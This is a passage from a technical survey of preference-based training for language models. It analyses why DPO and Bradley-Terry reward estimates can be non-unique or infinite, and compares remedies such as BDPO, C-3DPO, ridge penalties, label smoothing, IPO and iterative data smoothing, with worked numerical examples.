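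In the example, a policy is therefore a global minimizer if it gives w a probability of one in a million, l zero, and u the rest. A policy that gives w almost all the probability and l zero is also a global minimizer. Even with thousands of pairs, a minimizer can put nearly all its probability on responses that no rater has seen.

The assumption about the pairs fits most preference datasets. Giving each response its own parameter is an idealization, but Fisch and colleagues point out that a policy can have billions of parameters, far more than the number of comparisons.

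It may seem that β should prevent this, because in RLHF it sets the price of moving away from the reference. There, however, β multiplies a divergence that covers all the policy's responses, including u, so for any given rewards at most one of P, Q and R can be optimal. In DPO, β multiplies only the log-ratios of w and l. With equal reference probabilities, the loss is

log(1 + [π(l)/π(w)]^β),

which approaches 0 as π(l)/π(w) approaches 0, for any positive β. The value of β changes how far the policy has to move for a given loss. To bring the loss down to 0.05, w must be about 20 times as likely as l if β is 1, but about 8 trillion times as likely if β is 0.1. A larger β therefore slows the drift once the policy has separated the two responses, but the end point stays the same.

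### One equation for two probabilities

Preventing the ratio from becoming infinite would still not settle u's probability. Asadi, Han and colleagues (2025), in *C-3DPO*, show this with soft labels, which replace the target "w beats l with probability 1" with a probability of 1 − ε. The policy matches this target exactly when

π(w) = η π(l), where η = [(1 − ε)/ε]^(1/β) × π_ref(w)/π_ref(l).

This is one equation with two unknown probabilities. In the example, a target of 61.3% gives η = 100, and P, Q and R all meet that target exactly. Both probabilities can shrink towards zero together without changing the loss.

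Asadi and colleagues therefore add a second equation,

φ(π(w)) + φ(π(l)) = φ(π_ref(w)) + φ(π_ref(l)),

where φ is any strictly increasing or strictly decreasing function. Under this constraint, w and l can't both become less likely. Since w has to gain on l to meet the target, w's probability must rise and l's must fall.

They try two choices of φ. If φ(p) = p, the pair keeps its total probability. That total is 0.8 in the example, so a w-to-l ratio of 100 gives w a probability of 0.792 and l 0.008, and u stays at 0.2. If φ(p) = log p, the implicit rewards of w and l must add up to zero. A ratio of 100 would then require a probability of 4 for w, which is impossible. This conflict is unlikely with ordinary long responses, because a response with a probability of 10^(−60) can easily become ten times as likely.

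In practice, Asadi and colleagues add a small penalty for violating the equation instead of enforcing it exactly. They aligned Zephyr-7B-SFT, a 7-billion-parameter chat model, on UltraFeedback. They then used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to compare the aligned model's responses with those of a DPO-trained version on 200 held-out prompts. The logarithmic version did better than the version that fixes the total probability.

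### Which optimum training reaches

A bad optimum does no harm if training never gets near it. If each of the three responses has its own logit (its log-probability before normalization) and training starts from the reference policy, every DPO gradient step raises w's logit, lowers l's by the same amount and leaves u's unchanged. By the time the ratio of w's weight (the exponential of its logit) to l's reaches 100, w's weight has risen from 0.4 to 4, l's has fallen to 0.04 and u's is still 0.2. Dividing the weights by their sum gives policy R, in which u has lost most of its probability.

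RLHF would give the same result here. If we fitted a table of rewards by gradient descent, starting from zero and stopping at the same loss, the rewards would be 0.23 for w, −0.23 for l and 0 for u. R is the optimal policy for these rewards.

Ma, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient Imbalance in Direct Preference Optimization*, derive how a small training step changes each probability. For a single comparison with β = 1, their formula implies that

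change in π(u) = −γ (1 − κ) π(u) [π(w) − π(l)],

where κ is the fitted probability that w beats l, and γ depends on the step size. An unseen response therefore loses probability when the winner is more likely than the loser, and gains when the loser is more likely. If the reference probabilities were 0.1 for w, 0.7 for l and 0.2 for u, u would rise to 0.27 before w overtook l, and then fall.

When each response has its own logit, DPO can raise the probability of an unseen response for a while, but training on one pair eventually lowers it. The result can be much worse when the model's weights affect many responses at once.

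### When responses share words

Fisch and colleagues analyze a bag-of-words policy, which samples each token independently of the tokens before it. Each token i has one parameter θ_i, and its probability is proportional to exp θ_i.

Suppose w is "let dough rise longer", l is "let dough rise hotter", and the five distinct words in them are the whole vocabulary. If every θ starts at 0, each four-word string has probability 1/625, or 0.0016. The three words that w and l share cancel from the gradient, so training raises θ for "longer" and lowers θ for "hotter" by the same amount, τ.

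| τ | w | l | "longer longer longer longer" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0016 | 0.0016 | 0.0016 |
| 1 | 0.0020 | 0.0003 | 0.040 |
| 3 | 0.00007 | 0.0000002 | 0.57 |

The probability of the winner, w, rises slightly at first and then falls almost to zero. Raising the probability of "longer" makes w more likely at one of its four positions and less likely at the other three, where w has a different word. The policy eventually produces a string of repeated words that no rater has seen. At τ = 3 and β = 0.1, the DPO loss is still 0.44, so training would continue in the same direction.

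Fisch and colleagues prove this for any pair of responses of equal length. The winner's probability has an upper bound that never rises during training (here the bound is e^(−3τ)). Unless w and l contain the same tokens in the same numbers, the log-probability of another string also rises steadily relative to that of w. That string repeats the token whose count in w most exceeds its count in l.

The effect on the winner's probability depends on how similar the two responses are. If w and l were four-word responses with no word in common, w's probability would rise from 0.00024 towards 0.0039, because every word in w would gain probability. Stopping training early enough to preserve the winner's probability in similar pairs therefore leaves the policy undertrained on dissimilar pairs.

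A real language model can learn to make "longer" more likely only after "rise", so it won't necessarily end up repeating one word. The example is best read as showing that gradient descent on ordinary shared weights can take a harmless policy to a very bad solution.

### Small networks and zero probabilities

In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) tested DPO on small networks with eight prompts and eight possible responses. Each prompt had one best response, and the preference data covered only some of the pairs. DPO raised the probability of one unseen response from 0.11 to 0.23. The researchers compared DPO with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm widely used for RLHF. PPO's reward model gave some unseen responses rewards that were too high, but PPO kept their probabilities low. The researchers attribute this to the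 KL penalty, which PPO calculates on responses sampled from the policy during training, including responses missing from the data.

They also prove that every policy RLHF can reach with a fitted reward model minimizes the DPO loss, but that RLHF can't reach every policy that minimizes the DPO loss. Their counterexample has three responses with reference probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and one comparison, in which the first response beats the second. A policy that gives the responses probabilities of 0.1, 0 and 0.9 minimizes the DPO loss, but RLHF can't produce it because the third response has zero probability under the reference policy.

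This counterexample requires the reference to give some response zero probability. If the reference gives every response a positive probability, any policy with positive probabilities is the RLHF optimum for its own implicit rewards. Those rewards fit the comparisons exactly as well as the policy does, so RLHF could produce even Q if the reward model happened to learn Q's implicit rewards.

Ma and colleagues dispute the counterexample for a different reason. In their formula, a response's probability changes in proportion to its current value, so a response that starts at zero stays at zero. If the policy starts as a copy of the reference, DPO training can never reach (0.1, 0, 0.9).

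Both results are correct. Xu, Fu and colleagues describe every policy that minimizes the loss, while Ma and colleagues describe the policies that gradient steps can reach from the reference. For language models, the difference matters little in practice because unseen responses almost never start with a probability of exactly zero.

### Comparison with balanced losses

Ma and colleagues also claim that DPO often overestimates unseen responses less than "balanced" losses do. They call a loss balanced if its derivatives with respect to the winner's and loser's probabilities sum to zero. The DPO loss is unbalanced because its derivative with respect to l's probability is larger by a factor of π(w)/π(l), which is 100 under policy P. However, this imbalance depends on taking derivatives with respect to probabilities. In logits, which are closer to what a network adjusts, the DPO steps for w and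 l are equal and opposite.

To compare the losses, Ma and colleagues define a net pull for each response, which is positive if the response wins more often than the policy predicts. Under DPO, an unseen response loses probability in proportion to the sum of pull × probability over the compared responses. A balanced loss replaces this with the sum of pull × probability squared. Their Theorem 7 shows that, after an adjustment for scale, the sum is smaller for the balanced loss, so unseen responses end up with more probability than under DPO.

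The theorem assumes that how often a response is expected to win under the policy is independent of how often raters prefer it, so the policy's probabilities contain no information about quality. Under this assumption both sums are negative, so DPO also raises the probability of unseen responses, but by less. The formula for expected wins under the policy also omits the reference probabilities, which is correct only if the reference gives every compared response the same probability.

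| Result | Parameters | Optimizer | Reference policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fisch and colleagues: optima can almost abandon the winners | one per response | any; the result covers all global minimizers | positive for every response |
| Fisch and colleagues: the bag-of-words winner loses to a repeated word | one per token | gradient descent from a uniform policy | positive for both responses |
| Xu, Fu and colleagues: DPO has optima that RLHF lacks | unrestricted | any; the result covers all minimizers | zero for the unseen response |
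| Ma and colleagues: a response at zero stays at zero | logits whose gradients are nearly orthogonal and equally large | gradient steps from the reference | zero for the unseen response |
| Ma and colleagues: unseen responses gain less than under balanced losses | the same | gradient steps with β = 1 | equal for all compared responses |

If the gradients of different responses are nearly orthogonal, training on one response barely changes the logits of the others. Ma and colleagues justify this assumption by arguing that random directions in a very large parameter space are almost orthogonal. But the gradients of similar responses are not random, and in the bag-of-words example, the damage comes entirely from the parameters that responses share.

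Ma and colleagues also ran a toy experiment with 20 prompts and 20 responses, in which raters' preference for a response fell gradually with its distance from the best one. The average reward under DPO was 4.28 when the training data included every prompt-response combination, 3.98 when it omitted 20% of them and 4.71 when it omitted 40%. Ma and colleagues saw no obvious problem with unseen responses. They suggest that the problem in the experiment by Xu, Fu and colleagues came from its extreme preferences, in which one response was best and all the others were equally good.

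That may be part of the explanation, but the two experiments also started from different reference policies. Ma and colleagues made theirs by first running 300 steps of DPO, so winners were probably already more likely than losers. In that case, their formula predicts that unseen responses lose probability.

They also propose a more balanced version of DPO, which raised a 7-billion-parameter Llama model's share of safe responses from 68.2% to 86.2%. In their introduction, they say this version also reduces overestimation of unseen responses. But Theorem 7 predicts more overestimation under a balanced loss, so the improvement in safety probably has another cause.

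### Language models

Xu, Fu and colleagues also trained Code Llama 34B on CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems. The model solved 15.2% of the test problems before preference training. After one epoch of DPO on correct and incorrect programs, it solved none and produced many meaningless snippets of code. When trained instead using PPO with a reward for passing tests, it solved 22.4%. The collapse under DPO looks like what Fisch and colleagues describe, but Xu, Fu and colleagues do not report how the probabilities of the correct training programs changed.

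Their safety experiment is harder to interpret. After DPO, a Llama-2-7B model that had learned to follow instructions from a different dataset gave safe responses 55.4% of the time. Fine-tuning the model on safe responses from the preference data before DPO raised this to 71.8%. The gain may come from a better match between the policy and the data, but the extra fine-tuning also taught the model safe responses directly.

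In *Rethinking DPO*, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) measured the probabilities directly while training Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, for 100 epochs on 1% of UltraFeedback. Under DPO, the log-probabilities of winners and losers both fell, and those of losers fell further. The log of their combined probability, log[π(w) + π(l)], also fell gradually. They used many epochs and little data to make the dynamics visible, so ordinary training may well show a weaker effect. They also tested a 7-billion-parameter version of the model, but only on benchmarks.

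Because the winners and losers lost probability, the total probability of all other responses must have risen. But these pairs lost only a tiny amount, because unseen responses have nearly all the probability both before and after training.

The fall matters if responses similar to the winners also become less likely. Cho and colleagues think this is likely, since a language model's probabilities for similar responses tend to move together, but the measurement doesn't test it. A large fall in the probability of a whole response can also come from small falls in the probabilities of its tokens. If a response has 200 tokens and the probability of each falls from 0.5 to 0.45, the response becomes more than a billion times less likely.

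### Bounding the effect of the loser

Cho and colleagues propose bounded DPO (BDPO) to stop a policy from lowering the loss by abandoning both responses. In the DPO loss, BDPO replaces the loser's probability with a mixture,

π_mix(l) = λ π_θ(l) + (1 − λ) π_ref(l),

where λ is between 0 and 1. The loss on one pair becomes

−log σ(β log[π_θ(w)/π_mix(l)] − β log[π_ref(w)/π_ref(l)]).

The mixture cannot fall below (1 − λ) π_ref(l), however unlikely l becomes. Beyond a certain point, training can reduce the loss only by making w more likely. With λ = 0.5, the BDPO loss in the three-response example is 0.693 for the reference policy, 0.640 for P and 0.854 for Q. Because Q has a higher loss than the reference policy, training that starts from the reference policy and lowers the loss at every step cannot reach Q.

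More generally, if training on a single pair starts at the reference and the loss falls at every step, w keeps at least a fraction 1 − λ of its reference probability. This is because the loss is no higher than at the start only if π_θ(w)/π_mix(l) is at least π_ref(w)/π_ref(l), and π_mix(l) is at least (1 − λ) π_ref(l). With many pairs, the average loss can fall while the loss on one pair rises, so the guarantee does not automatically hold.

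BDPO also has an extreme optimum, in which w has probability 1 and every other response has probability 0. A softmax can't reach these probabilities with finite parameters, so there is still no finite estimate. A policy close to this optimum would almost always reproduce the winning response from the training data.

Two earlier methods also try to protect the winner:

- DPOP adds a penalty when w becomes less likely than under the reference. A policy can offset the penalty by making l less likely still, so an optimum can have any positive probability for w and none for l.
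- DPO+NLL adds α times the negative log-probability of w to the loss. With the common settings β = 0.1 and α = 1, the added term pulls on w at least ten times as strongly as the DPO term.

DPOP, DPO+NLL and BDPO all raised the probabilities of the preferred responses in the experiment on 1% of UltraFeedback. DPO+NLL pushed these probabilities towards 100% and moved the policy far from the reference policy, while BDPO and DPOP kept it close.

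The benchmark differences are smaller. On IFEval, a test of instruction-following, the 0.5-billion-parameter model scored 23.0 after supervised fine-tuning, 25.3 after DPO and 27.2 after BDPO. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 72.7 with DPO and 74.3 with BDPO. Each result comes from a single run, so a difference of 1.6 points is weak evidence. DPO also improved on supervised fine-tuning, so its effect on the winners' probabilities did not ruin the policy.

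Asadi and colleagues report that raising the winner's probability doesn't always give the best final model, and that the best results usually come from making some unseen responses more likely. This is almost unavoidable for long responses, because nearly every good response a policy gives is unseen. C-3DPO and BDPO constrain the probabilities of w and l, but they don't determine which unseen responses gain probability.

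## Penalties, priors and soft labels that keep the estimate finite

Statisticians could keep Bradley-Terry estimates finite long before anyone trained a policy on preferences. Most of their methods keep the pairwise model and change the estimator, for example by adding a penalty on large rewards. Newer methods change the labels or the loss. All prevent infinite rewards, but only some determine the reward of an unseen response.

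### A penalty on squared rewards

The ridge penalty replaces the log-likelihood ℓ(r) with

ℓ(r) − λ Σ r(x, y)²,

where the sum runs over the responses and λ is a positive number that the developer chooses. As Fang and colleagues note, a unique solution then exists whatever the raters picked.

If every reward is 0, each of the N comparisons has probability 1/2, so the penalized objective is −N log 2. The log-likelihood is never positive, so any rewards that give at least this value must satisfy Σ r² ≤ (N log 2)/λ. These rewards form a closed and bounded set, on which the objective, being continuous, reaches its maximum. The penalty makes the objective strictly concave, so the maximum is unique by the same averaging argument as under Ford's condition.

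The proof doesn't need Ford's condition or a connected comparison graph, and it works even with infinitely many possible responses. A nonzero reward for an unseen response adds to the penalty without improving the fit, so every unseen response gets exactly 0 and only the rewards of the compared responses are left to estimate.

On the bread prompt, A beat B once and nobody compared C with anything. Let λ be 0.05. At the maximum, B's reward is minus A's, and

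1 − σ(r_A − r_B) = 0.1 r_A,

which gives A about 1.06, B about −1.06 and C exactly 0. The model predicts that A beats B 89% of the time and that C beats B 74% of the time. The second prediction comes entirely from the penalty. A string of random characters is also an unseen response with a reward of 0, so the model predicts that 74% of raters would prefer it to B's advice about yeast.

The size of the gap between A and B also depends mainly on the penalty. On the same data, the gap is 0.67 when λ is 0.5, 2.13 when λ is 0.05 and 3.91 when λ is 0.005. Li and Xu note more generally that when the data are separated, the strength of the regularizer largely determines the size of the estimate in the direction where it would otherwise diverge.

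A ridge penalty is equivalent to a Gaussian prior. With λ = 0.05, the estimate is the most probable set of rewards if each reward comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 10. This suggests choosing λ to match the expected spread of rewards. The agreement rate of InstructGPT's contractors implied a typical gap of about 1.6 between two rewards, which is the gap expected if the rewards are independent and each have a variance of 1.3. That variance corresponds to a λ of about 0.4, which would reduce A's lead over B to only 0.8.

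In a reward model, developers can penalize the weights instead of the rewards. If the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features, the same proof gives a unique set of weights, and a feature that never differs between the two responses in a pair gets a weight of 0. If training also updates the hidden layers, a finite optimum still exists, but there may be several because the log-likelihood is no longer concave in the weights.

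### Fictitious comparisons

Adding small fictitious wins and losses to the data also keeps rewards finite. In *Prior Distributions for the Bradley-Terry Model of Paired Comparisons*, Whelan (2017) judges such methods by four requirements for rating sports teams. A prior should treat all teams alike, treat winning and losing alike, be a proper probability distribution, and give the same results for the remaining teams if one team is removed. The last requirement matters most for language models because their list of possible responses is endless.

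The Gaussian prior and a generalized logistic prior both meet all four. The latter amounts to giving every response η wins and η losses against a fictitious opponent whose reward is fixed at 0. Ford's condition then holds for any finite list, because every response has both beaten the opponent and lost to it. With η = 0.1, the estimated rewards are 1.38 for A, −1.38 for B and 0 for C.

In 2000, Gregory Conner and Christopher Grant proposed adding ε wins in each direction between every pair on the list. This also guarantees a unique finite estimate, but Whelan shows that priors of this form fail the fourth requirement. On the bread prompt with ε = 0.1, A leads B by 2.40 if they are the only responses on the list, by 1.98 if C is on it too, by 0.95 with ten unseen responses and by 0.02 with a thousand. Each unseen response adds fictitious evidence that A and B are equally good, so if the list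 included every possible response, the rater's choice would have almost no effect on the estimate.

Yan's method avoids this by adding the fictitious wins only between responses that raters have compared. This gives a finite maximum, but the method still needs a connected comparison graph, so C's reward remains arbitrary.

Yan changed Conner and Grant's method, which gives every pair fictitious wins, because its ranking can depend on ε. In his example, item 1 beats item 2 in two of three comparisons and item 4 in their only comparison, while item 4 beats item 3 in two of three. Conner and Grant's method ranks item 2 above item 4 when ε = 0.1 but below it when ε = 0.5. Under Yan's method, the strengths of items 2 and 4 relative to item 1 are (1 + ε)/(2 + ε) and ε/(1 + ε), so item 2 ranks higher for every ε. Yan proves that ε never affects the ranking if every pair is compared equally often,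 and conjectures that this also holds for other designs.

The gaps between items still depend heavily on ε. Item 3's strength is 0.0005 times item 1's when ε = 0.001 and half of item 1's when ε = 2. This matters to a developer because the size of the gaps affects the policy, though a league that only wants a ranking can ignore it.

### Bounded rewards

A developer can also limit every reward to a range from −M to M. The likelihood then has a maximum, because the permitted rewards form a closed and bounded set. In the bread example, A gets M and B gets −M, but C can have any reward in that range, so the maximum is not unique. The limits also create ties. If A's wins over D and E are the only comparisons, D and E both get −M, although the data contain no evidence that they are equally good.

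The developer has to choose M in advance, and the gap between A and B is always 2M. Developers often bound a network's output with a function such as tanh, which approaches its limits but never reaches them. The rewards then stay finite, but the weights can still grow indefinitely.

### Soft labels

Conservative DPO (cDPO), which Eric Mitchell proposed, trains a policy on soft labels that give each recorded winner a probability of 1 − δ. This is also called label smoothing. If g is the winner's implicit reward minus the loser's, the loss on one triple is

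−(1 − δ) log σ(g) − δ log σ(−g).

The soft-label loss is lowest when σ(g) = 1 − δ, so the target gap g is log[(1 − δ)/δ], or 2.20 for δ = 0.1.

For a pair that raters compared once, adding ε wins in each direction, as Yan's penalized likelihood does, has the same effect as smoothing the label by δ = ε/(1 + 2ε). The two methods differ when raters compare the same pair many times. The number of fictitious wins stays fixed, so their influence shrinks as real comparisons accumulate, whereas label smoothing shifts every label by δ. If 84% of an unlimited number of raters prefer A, the true gap is 1.66, but smoothing with δ = 0.1 gives 1.22.

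Developers use soft labels mainly because some labels are wrong. *ROPO* (2024) cites studies that estimate 20–40% of preferences are incorrect or ambiguous, and one in which 10% more noise cut DPO's win rate by as much as 30%. Smoothing prevents a single wrong label from creating an infinite gap, but it doesn't identify the wrong labels, so a mistaken choice still puts the worse response ahead by 2.20.

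A finite target can also require a very large change in the policy. With β = 0.1, an implicit reward gap of 2.20 requires the ratio of the winner's probability to the loser's to rise by a factor of 9^10, or about 3.5 billion. Training may stop long before the ratio rises that far. Im and Li therefore analyse policies after a finite number of training steps instead of at convergence in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, and describe how noise weakens generalization for a broad family of losses, including DPO.

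Soft labels do not constrain the probability of an unseen response. Hong and colleagues' proof of non-uniqueness applies to any loss that has a minimum and depends only on differences between the implicit rewards of compared responses. When the only comparison is A's win over B, the cDPO loss has a minimum, so the unseen response C can have any probability between 0 and 1.

### A squared loss with a fixed target

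Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, trace DPO's infinite gaps under unanimous preferences to its use of log-odds, which have no upper limit. Their alternative, identity preference optimization (IPO), maximizes the average probability that the policy's response beats one from the data distribution, minus τ times the KL divergence from the reference. A probability cannot exceed 1, so even a unanimous preference cannot outweigh the divergence completely. For one triple, the loss is

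(h − 1/(2τ))², where h = log[π(w)/π_ref(w)] − log[π(l)/π_ref(l)].

With τ = 0.1, the target for h is 5, so the ratio of the winner's probability to the loser's should be about 148 times what it was under the reference. If h exceeds 5, the squared loss pushes it back down, whereas the DPO loss keeps decreasing as h grows.

To compare IPO with DPO, we can multiply h by τ, which plays the role of DPO's β. The target for the implicit reward gap is then 0.5 for any τ. If only a share p of raters prefer the winner, the target is p − 0.5. For example, if 73% prefer the winner, the target is 0.23, while the Bradley-Terry model gives a gap of 1.

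IPO always has a finite solution if each response has its own logit, because fitting h to fixed targets is a least-squares problem. But IPO does not determine the logit of an unseen response. Azar and colleagues prove that the optimum is unique if the data distribution can produce exactly the same responses as the reference policy. If the reference policy can produce a response C but the data distribution can't, changing C's logit doesn't change the loss.

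The paper tests IPO only on small bandit problems (choices from a short list of options). It also suggests that RLHF may suffer less than DPO from unanimous preferences because its separate reward model usually underfits the data. Infinite rewards would fit best, but the learned rewards stay finite, which keeps the final policy closer to the reference.

### Labels that change during training

*Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) updates the reward model in each epoch and then moves every label part of the way towards the model's current prediction. The method is meant for data in which some responses have far fewer comparisons than others.

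Suppose A's true reward is 1, B's and C's are 0, and raters compare A with B 1,000 times but with C only once. C wins that comparison with probability 0.27. If it does, maximum likelihood puts C infinitely far above A, and a policy that maximizes reward will choose C. Under iterative data smoothing, the 1,000 comparisons separate A from B before their labels have changed much. The single comparison changes C's reward so slowly that the comparison's label reaches the model's prediction while the reward is still small.

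When one response has won every comparison with the other, training can come to rest at any gap for which the label equals the predicted probability. This contradicts Zhu and colleagues' Theorem 3.3, according to which training can come to rest only at a gap of 0 and a label of 1/2. If the theorem held, training for long enough would erase every preference. Its equations also use one shared label for each pair, whereas the algorithm updates a separate label for each comparison.

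With separate labels, the result is a ridge estimate. Let a be the step size for rewards, b the step size for labels and N the number of comparisons, and suppose that each response has its own reward, starting at 0. In each epoch, a response's reward rises by a/N times the difference between its wins according to the current labels and its expected wins under the model. Its wins according to the labels fall by b times the same difference, provided the steps are small. The two changes are always in the same ratio, and training stops when the labels match the predictions. The final rewards therefore satisfy

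actual wins − expected wins = (bN/a) × reward

for every response, which is the condition for the maximum under a ridge penalty with λ = bN/(2a). Zhu and colleagues' simulations use a = 0.01 and b = 0.001. With a single comparison between A and B, these values give λ = 0.05, and the rewards are again 1.06 and −1.06.

In the example with 1,001 comparisons, the same step sizes give a λ of about 50. If C wins its only comparison, A scores 0.40, C 0.01 and B −0.40, so A correctly ranks first. With λ = 0.05, C would score 1.74 higher than A. Both penalties keep the estimates finite, but only the stronger one prevents a single unlucky comparison from putting C first. It also shrinks A's lead over B from 1 to 0.80.

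Zhu and colleagues also tested iterative data smoothing on neural reward models with 125 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters. The prompts and responses came from a public dataset of human preferences, but a 6-billion-parameter reward model supplied the labels, and its scores were treated as the true reward. With the ordinary loss, performance on held-out comparisons worsened after one or two epochs, while with smoothing it kept improving. Policies trained on the ordinary reward models began to lose true reward within a few thousand steps, while those trained on the smoothed models kept gaining. Part of the benefit may come from a separate step, in which the researchers returned to the best checkpoint at the end of each epoch.

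For the bread prompt, with one win for A over B and an unseen C, the remedies give the following rewards.

| Remedy | A's reward minus B's | C's reward | Failure cured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge penalty, λ = 0.05 | 2.13 | 0 | both |
| 0.1 wins and losses against a fixed opponent | 2.76 | 0 | both |
| 0.1 wins each way between all three responses | 1.98 | 0 | both, but the gap depends on the length of the list |
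| Yan's penalized likelihood, ε = 0.1 | 2.40 | arbitrary | no finite maximum |
| Rewards between −3 and 3 | 6 | anything from −3 to 3 | no finite maximum |
| cDPO, δ = 0.1 | 2.20 | arbitrary | no finite maximum |
| IPO | 0.5 | arbitrary | no finite maximum |
| Iterative data smoothing, steps of 0.01 and 0.001 | 2.13 | 0, its starting value | both |

### A prior centred on the reference policy

Whelan rules out priors that favour some teams over others, because a rating system should be fair to teams that have not yet played. Responses don't need to be treated fairly in this way, and a developer knows a good deal about them before raters compare them. For example, the reference policy gives almost no probability to random characters. Whelan describes a Gaussian prior, proposed by Leonard in 1977, that allows a different mean for each item, so a developer could use this knowledge to set the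 means.

A prior could set each response's mean reward to a fixed multiple of its log-probability under the reference. This would correctly give random characters a very low reward. But log-probability also falls as a response gets longer, so this prior would strongly favour short responses. If each token has a probability of 0.5 and the multiple is 0.1, the mean is −13.9 for 200 tokens and −27.7 for 400.

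Centring the policy on the reference is more natural and requires only a ridge penalty on the rewards, followed by the usual RLHF objective. With no comparisons, every reward is 0 and the optimal policy is the reference policy. With comparisons, the unseen responses keep their reference probabilities relative to one another. In the bread example with λ = 0.05, β = 1 and reference probabilities of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 for A, B and C, the policy's probabilities are 0.29, 0.10 and 0.60. Random characters still have a higher reward than B, but the policy almost never produces them because their reference probability is close to 0.

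The β in DPO cannot replace this prior, because A's single win over B still drives the odds of A over B to infinity for any β. With the prior, the reward gap stops at 2.13, and β controls how far the policy moves from the reference. The odds rise by a factor of exp(2.13/β), which is 8.4 for β = 1 and 1.7 billion for β = 0.1.

When the prior is added to DPO as a penalty on squared implicit rewards, it has to cover unseen responses as well as the winner and the loser. Penalizing only the winner and the loser keeps their implicit rewards finite, but the loss still doesn't depend on how the policy divides the remaining probability among unseen responses. The penalty can cover these by, for instance, including samples from the policy or the reference, as some pessimistic methods do.

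## Comparing the preferred response with all other responses

No response would be unseen if every choice in the data counted as a choice among all possible responses. Hong and colleagues propose a preference model of this kind, the Infinite Preference Model. It takes the first step of the Plackett-Luce model, in which the rater picks the best response from a list, and extends the list to every finite string of tokens. The probability that y is preferred to all other responses is

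p(y | x) = exp r(x, y) / Σ exp r(x, y′),

where the sum runs over every possible response y′. Hong and colleagues call this an energy-based model, a general term for models in which the probability of something is proportional to the exponential of a learned score.

This p is the probability that raters consider y the best response, not the probability that a policy produces it. If A, B and C were the only responses to the bread prompt, with rewards 1, 0 and 0, raters would pick A with probability 0.58. With the same rewards, β = 1 and the earlier reference probabilities, the optimal policy produces A with probability 0.23, because the reference policy rarely produces A.

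### The uniqueness theorem

As in DPO, the policy's implicit reward r̂ takes the place of r. This gives the fitted probability

q(y | x) = exp r̂(x, y) / Σ exp r̂(x, y′),

and training minimizes −Σ p(y | x) log q(y | x), the average loss over an unlimited number of choices. Theorem 3.1 says that this loss has exactly one minimizer, and that a policy reaches it if and only if r̂(x, y) = r(x, y) + C(x) for every response. The policy is then the RLHF optimum, π_r.

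The loss equals a constant plus the KL divergence of q from p, which is zero only when q = p. Taking logarithms of q = p shows that the two rewards differ by a constant for each prompt. That constant has only one possible value because the policy's probabilities must add up to one.

The theorem requires the sum in the denominator to be finite, and Hong and colleagues guarantee this with two assumptions in the appendix. Under Assumption B.1, only finitely many responses have a positive probability of being preferred to all others. Under Assumption B.2, these responses have rewards below plus infinity, while the reward of every other response goes to minus infinity. Together, the assumptions mean that people would only ever prefer a finite set of responses, though the set may be very large.

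Taken literally, these assumptions mean that a softmax cannot reach the optimum, because an implicit reward of minus infinity requires a policy probability of exactly zero. The theorem's unique minimizer would then be a set of infinite rewards, which counts as having no finite estimate in Ford's theorem. However, Hong and colleagues note that other assumptions would also work. If every reward is finite and the sum still converges, the proof still works and the minimizer is finite too.

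### When the sum is finite

At the start of training, every implicit reward is 0, so every term in the sum is 1. The sum has infinitely many terms, so it diverges and q is undefined.

The sum can converge only if finitely many responses have rewards above any given level. Suppose the reward depends only on length and falls by c per token. The total contribution of all strings of length L is proportional to (50,000 × e^(−c))^L, so the sum over all lengths is finite only if c exceeds log 50,000, or about 10.8. With β = 0.01, the value in most of Hong and colleagues' experiments, an implicit reward can fall this fast only if the ratio of the policy's probability to the reference's drops by a factor of about 10^470 with each extra token.

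A maximum length makes the sum finite for any finite rewards, but the model's predictions can still be absurd. Suppose raters choose A over any meaningless string 99.9% of the time and misclick otherwise, which puts A's reward 6.9 above the string's. The 2.5 billion strings of two tokens together contribute about 2.5 million times as much to the sum as A does. The model therefore predicts that a rater who could see all the responses would pick A with probability at most 0.0000004. This is the near-duplicate problem on a much larger scale, because the choice axiom treats each meaningless string as a separate option with its own chance of being chosen.

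### A finite sample of choices

Suppose 100 raters could each name the best of all possible responses to the bread prompt, and 70 named A and 30 named C. If each response has its own reward, the best fit gives A a probability of 0.7 and C a probability of 0.3. C's reward is then 0.85 below A's, and the rewards of B and every other string go to minus infinity, so no finite set of rewards maximizes the likelihood.

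This is because no finite sample satisfies Ford's condition. Each choice adds an arrow from the chosen response to every other response, so a response that nobody chose has no arrow out. A finite number of raters can choose only a finite number of responses, which always leaves some unchosen. On a list of three responses, by contrast, three comparisons in a cycle are enough to give the Bradley-Terry model a finite estimate.

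The theorem's guarantee therefore applies only to unlimited data. With unlimited data, the Bradley-Terry model also has a unique estimate if the model is correct and chains of possible comparisons link all the responses. Hong and colleagues' non-uniqueness result (Proposition B.5) assumes that some response never enters the data, while Theorem 3.1 assumes that the data distribution is p itself, which covers every response that raters might consider best. Much of the contrast between the two models comes from this difference in assumptions.

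In the Infinite Preference Model, an unseen response's reward is no longer arbitrary. It appears in the denominator of every choice probability, so fitting pushes it down without limit. A good answer that no rater named is therefore treated the same as random characters. If each response's reward is a free parameter, the optimal policy would only repeat the responses that raters named.

### Winners of pairs are not samples from p

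No rater can compare a response with all others, so Hong and colleagues use the winners in ordinary preference data instead. They argue that a winner has beaten its loser and would beat infinitely many arbitrary strings, and that under Assumption B.1 only finitely many responses could be better than it.

But that finite number can be very large, and the distribution of winners depends heavily on where the responses came from. If both responses in a pair are drawn independently from a distribution μ, the probability that the winner is y equals 2μ(y) times y's average probability of beating a response drawn from μ, so it is at most 2μ(y), however good y is.

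In the bread example, suppose a developer draws pairs from the reference policy, which assigns probabilities of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 to A, B and C, and their true rewards are 1, 0 and 0.

| Response | Probability of being preferred to all others | Share of winners |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.58 | 0.14 |
| B | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| C | 0.21 | 0.57 |

An Infinite Preference Model fitted to the winners would put A's reward 0.70 below B's, although A is the best response. It would also put C's reward 0.69 above B's, although B and C are equally good. More data would make these values more precise but would not correct them. DPO avoids this error because the losers come from the same source as the winners, so the rate at which the source produces each response cancels out.

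### From an infinite sum to a few negatives

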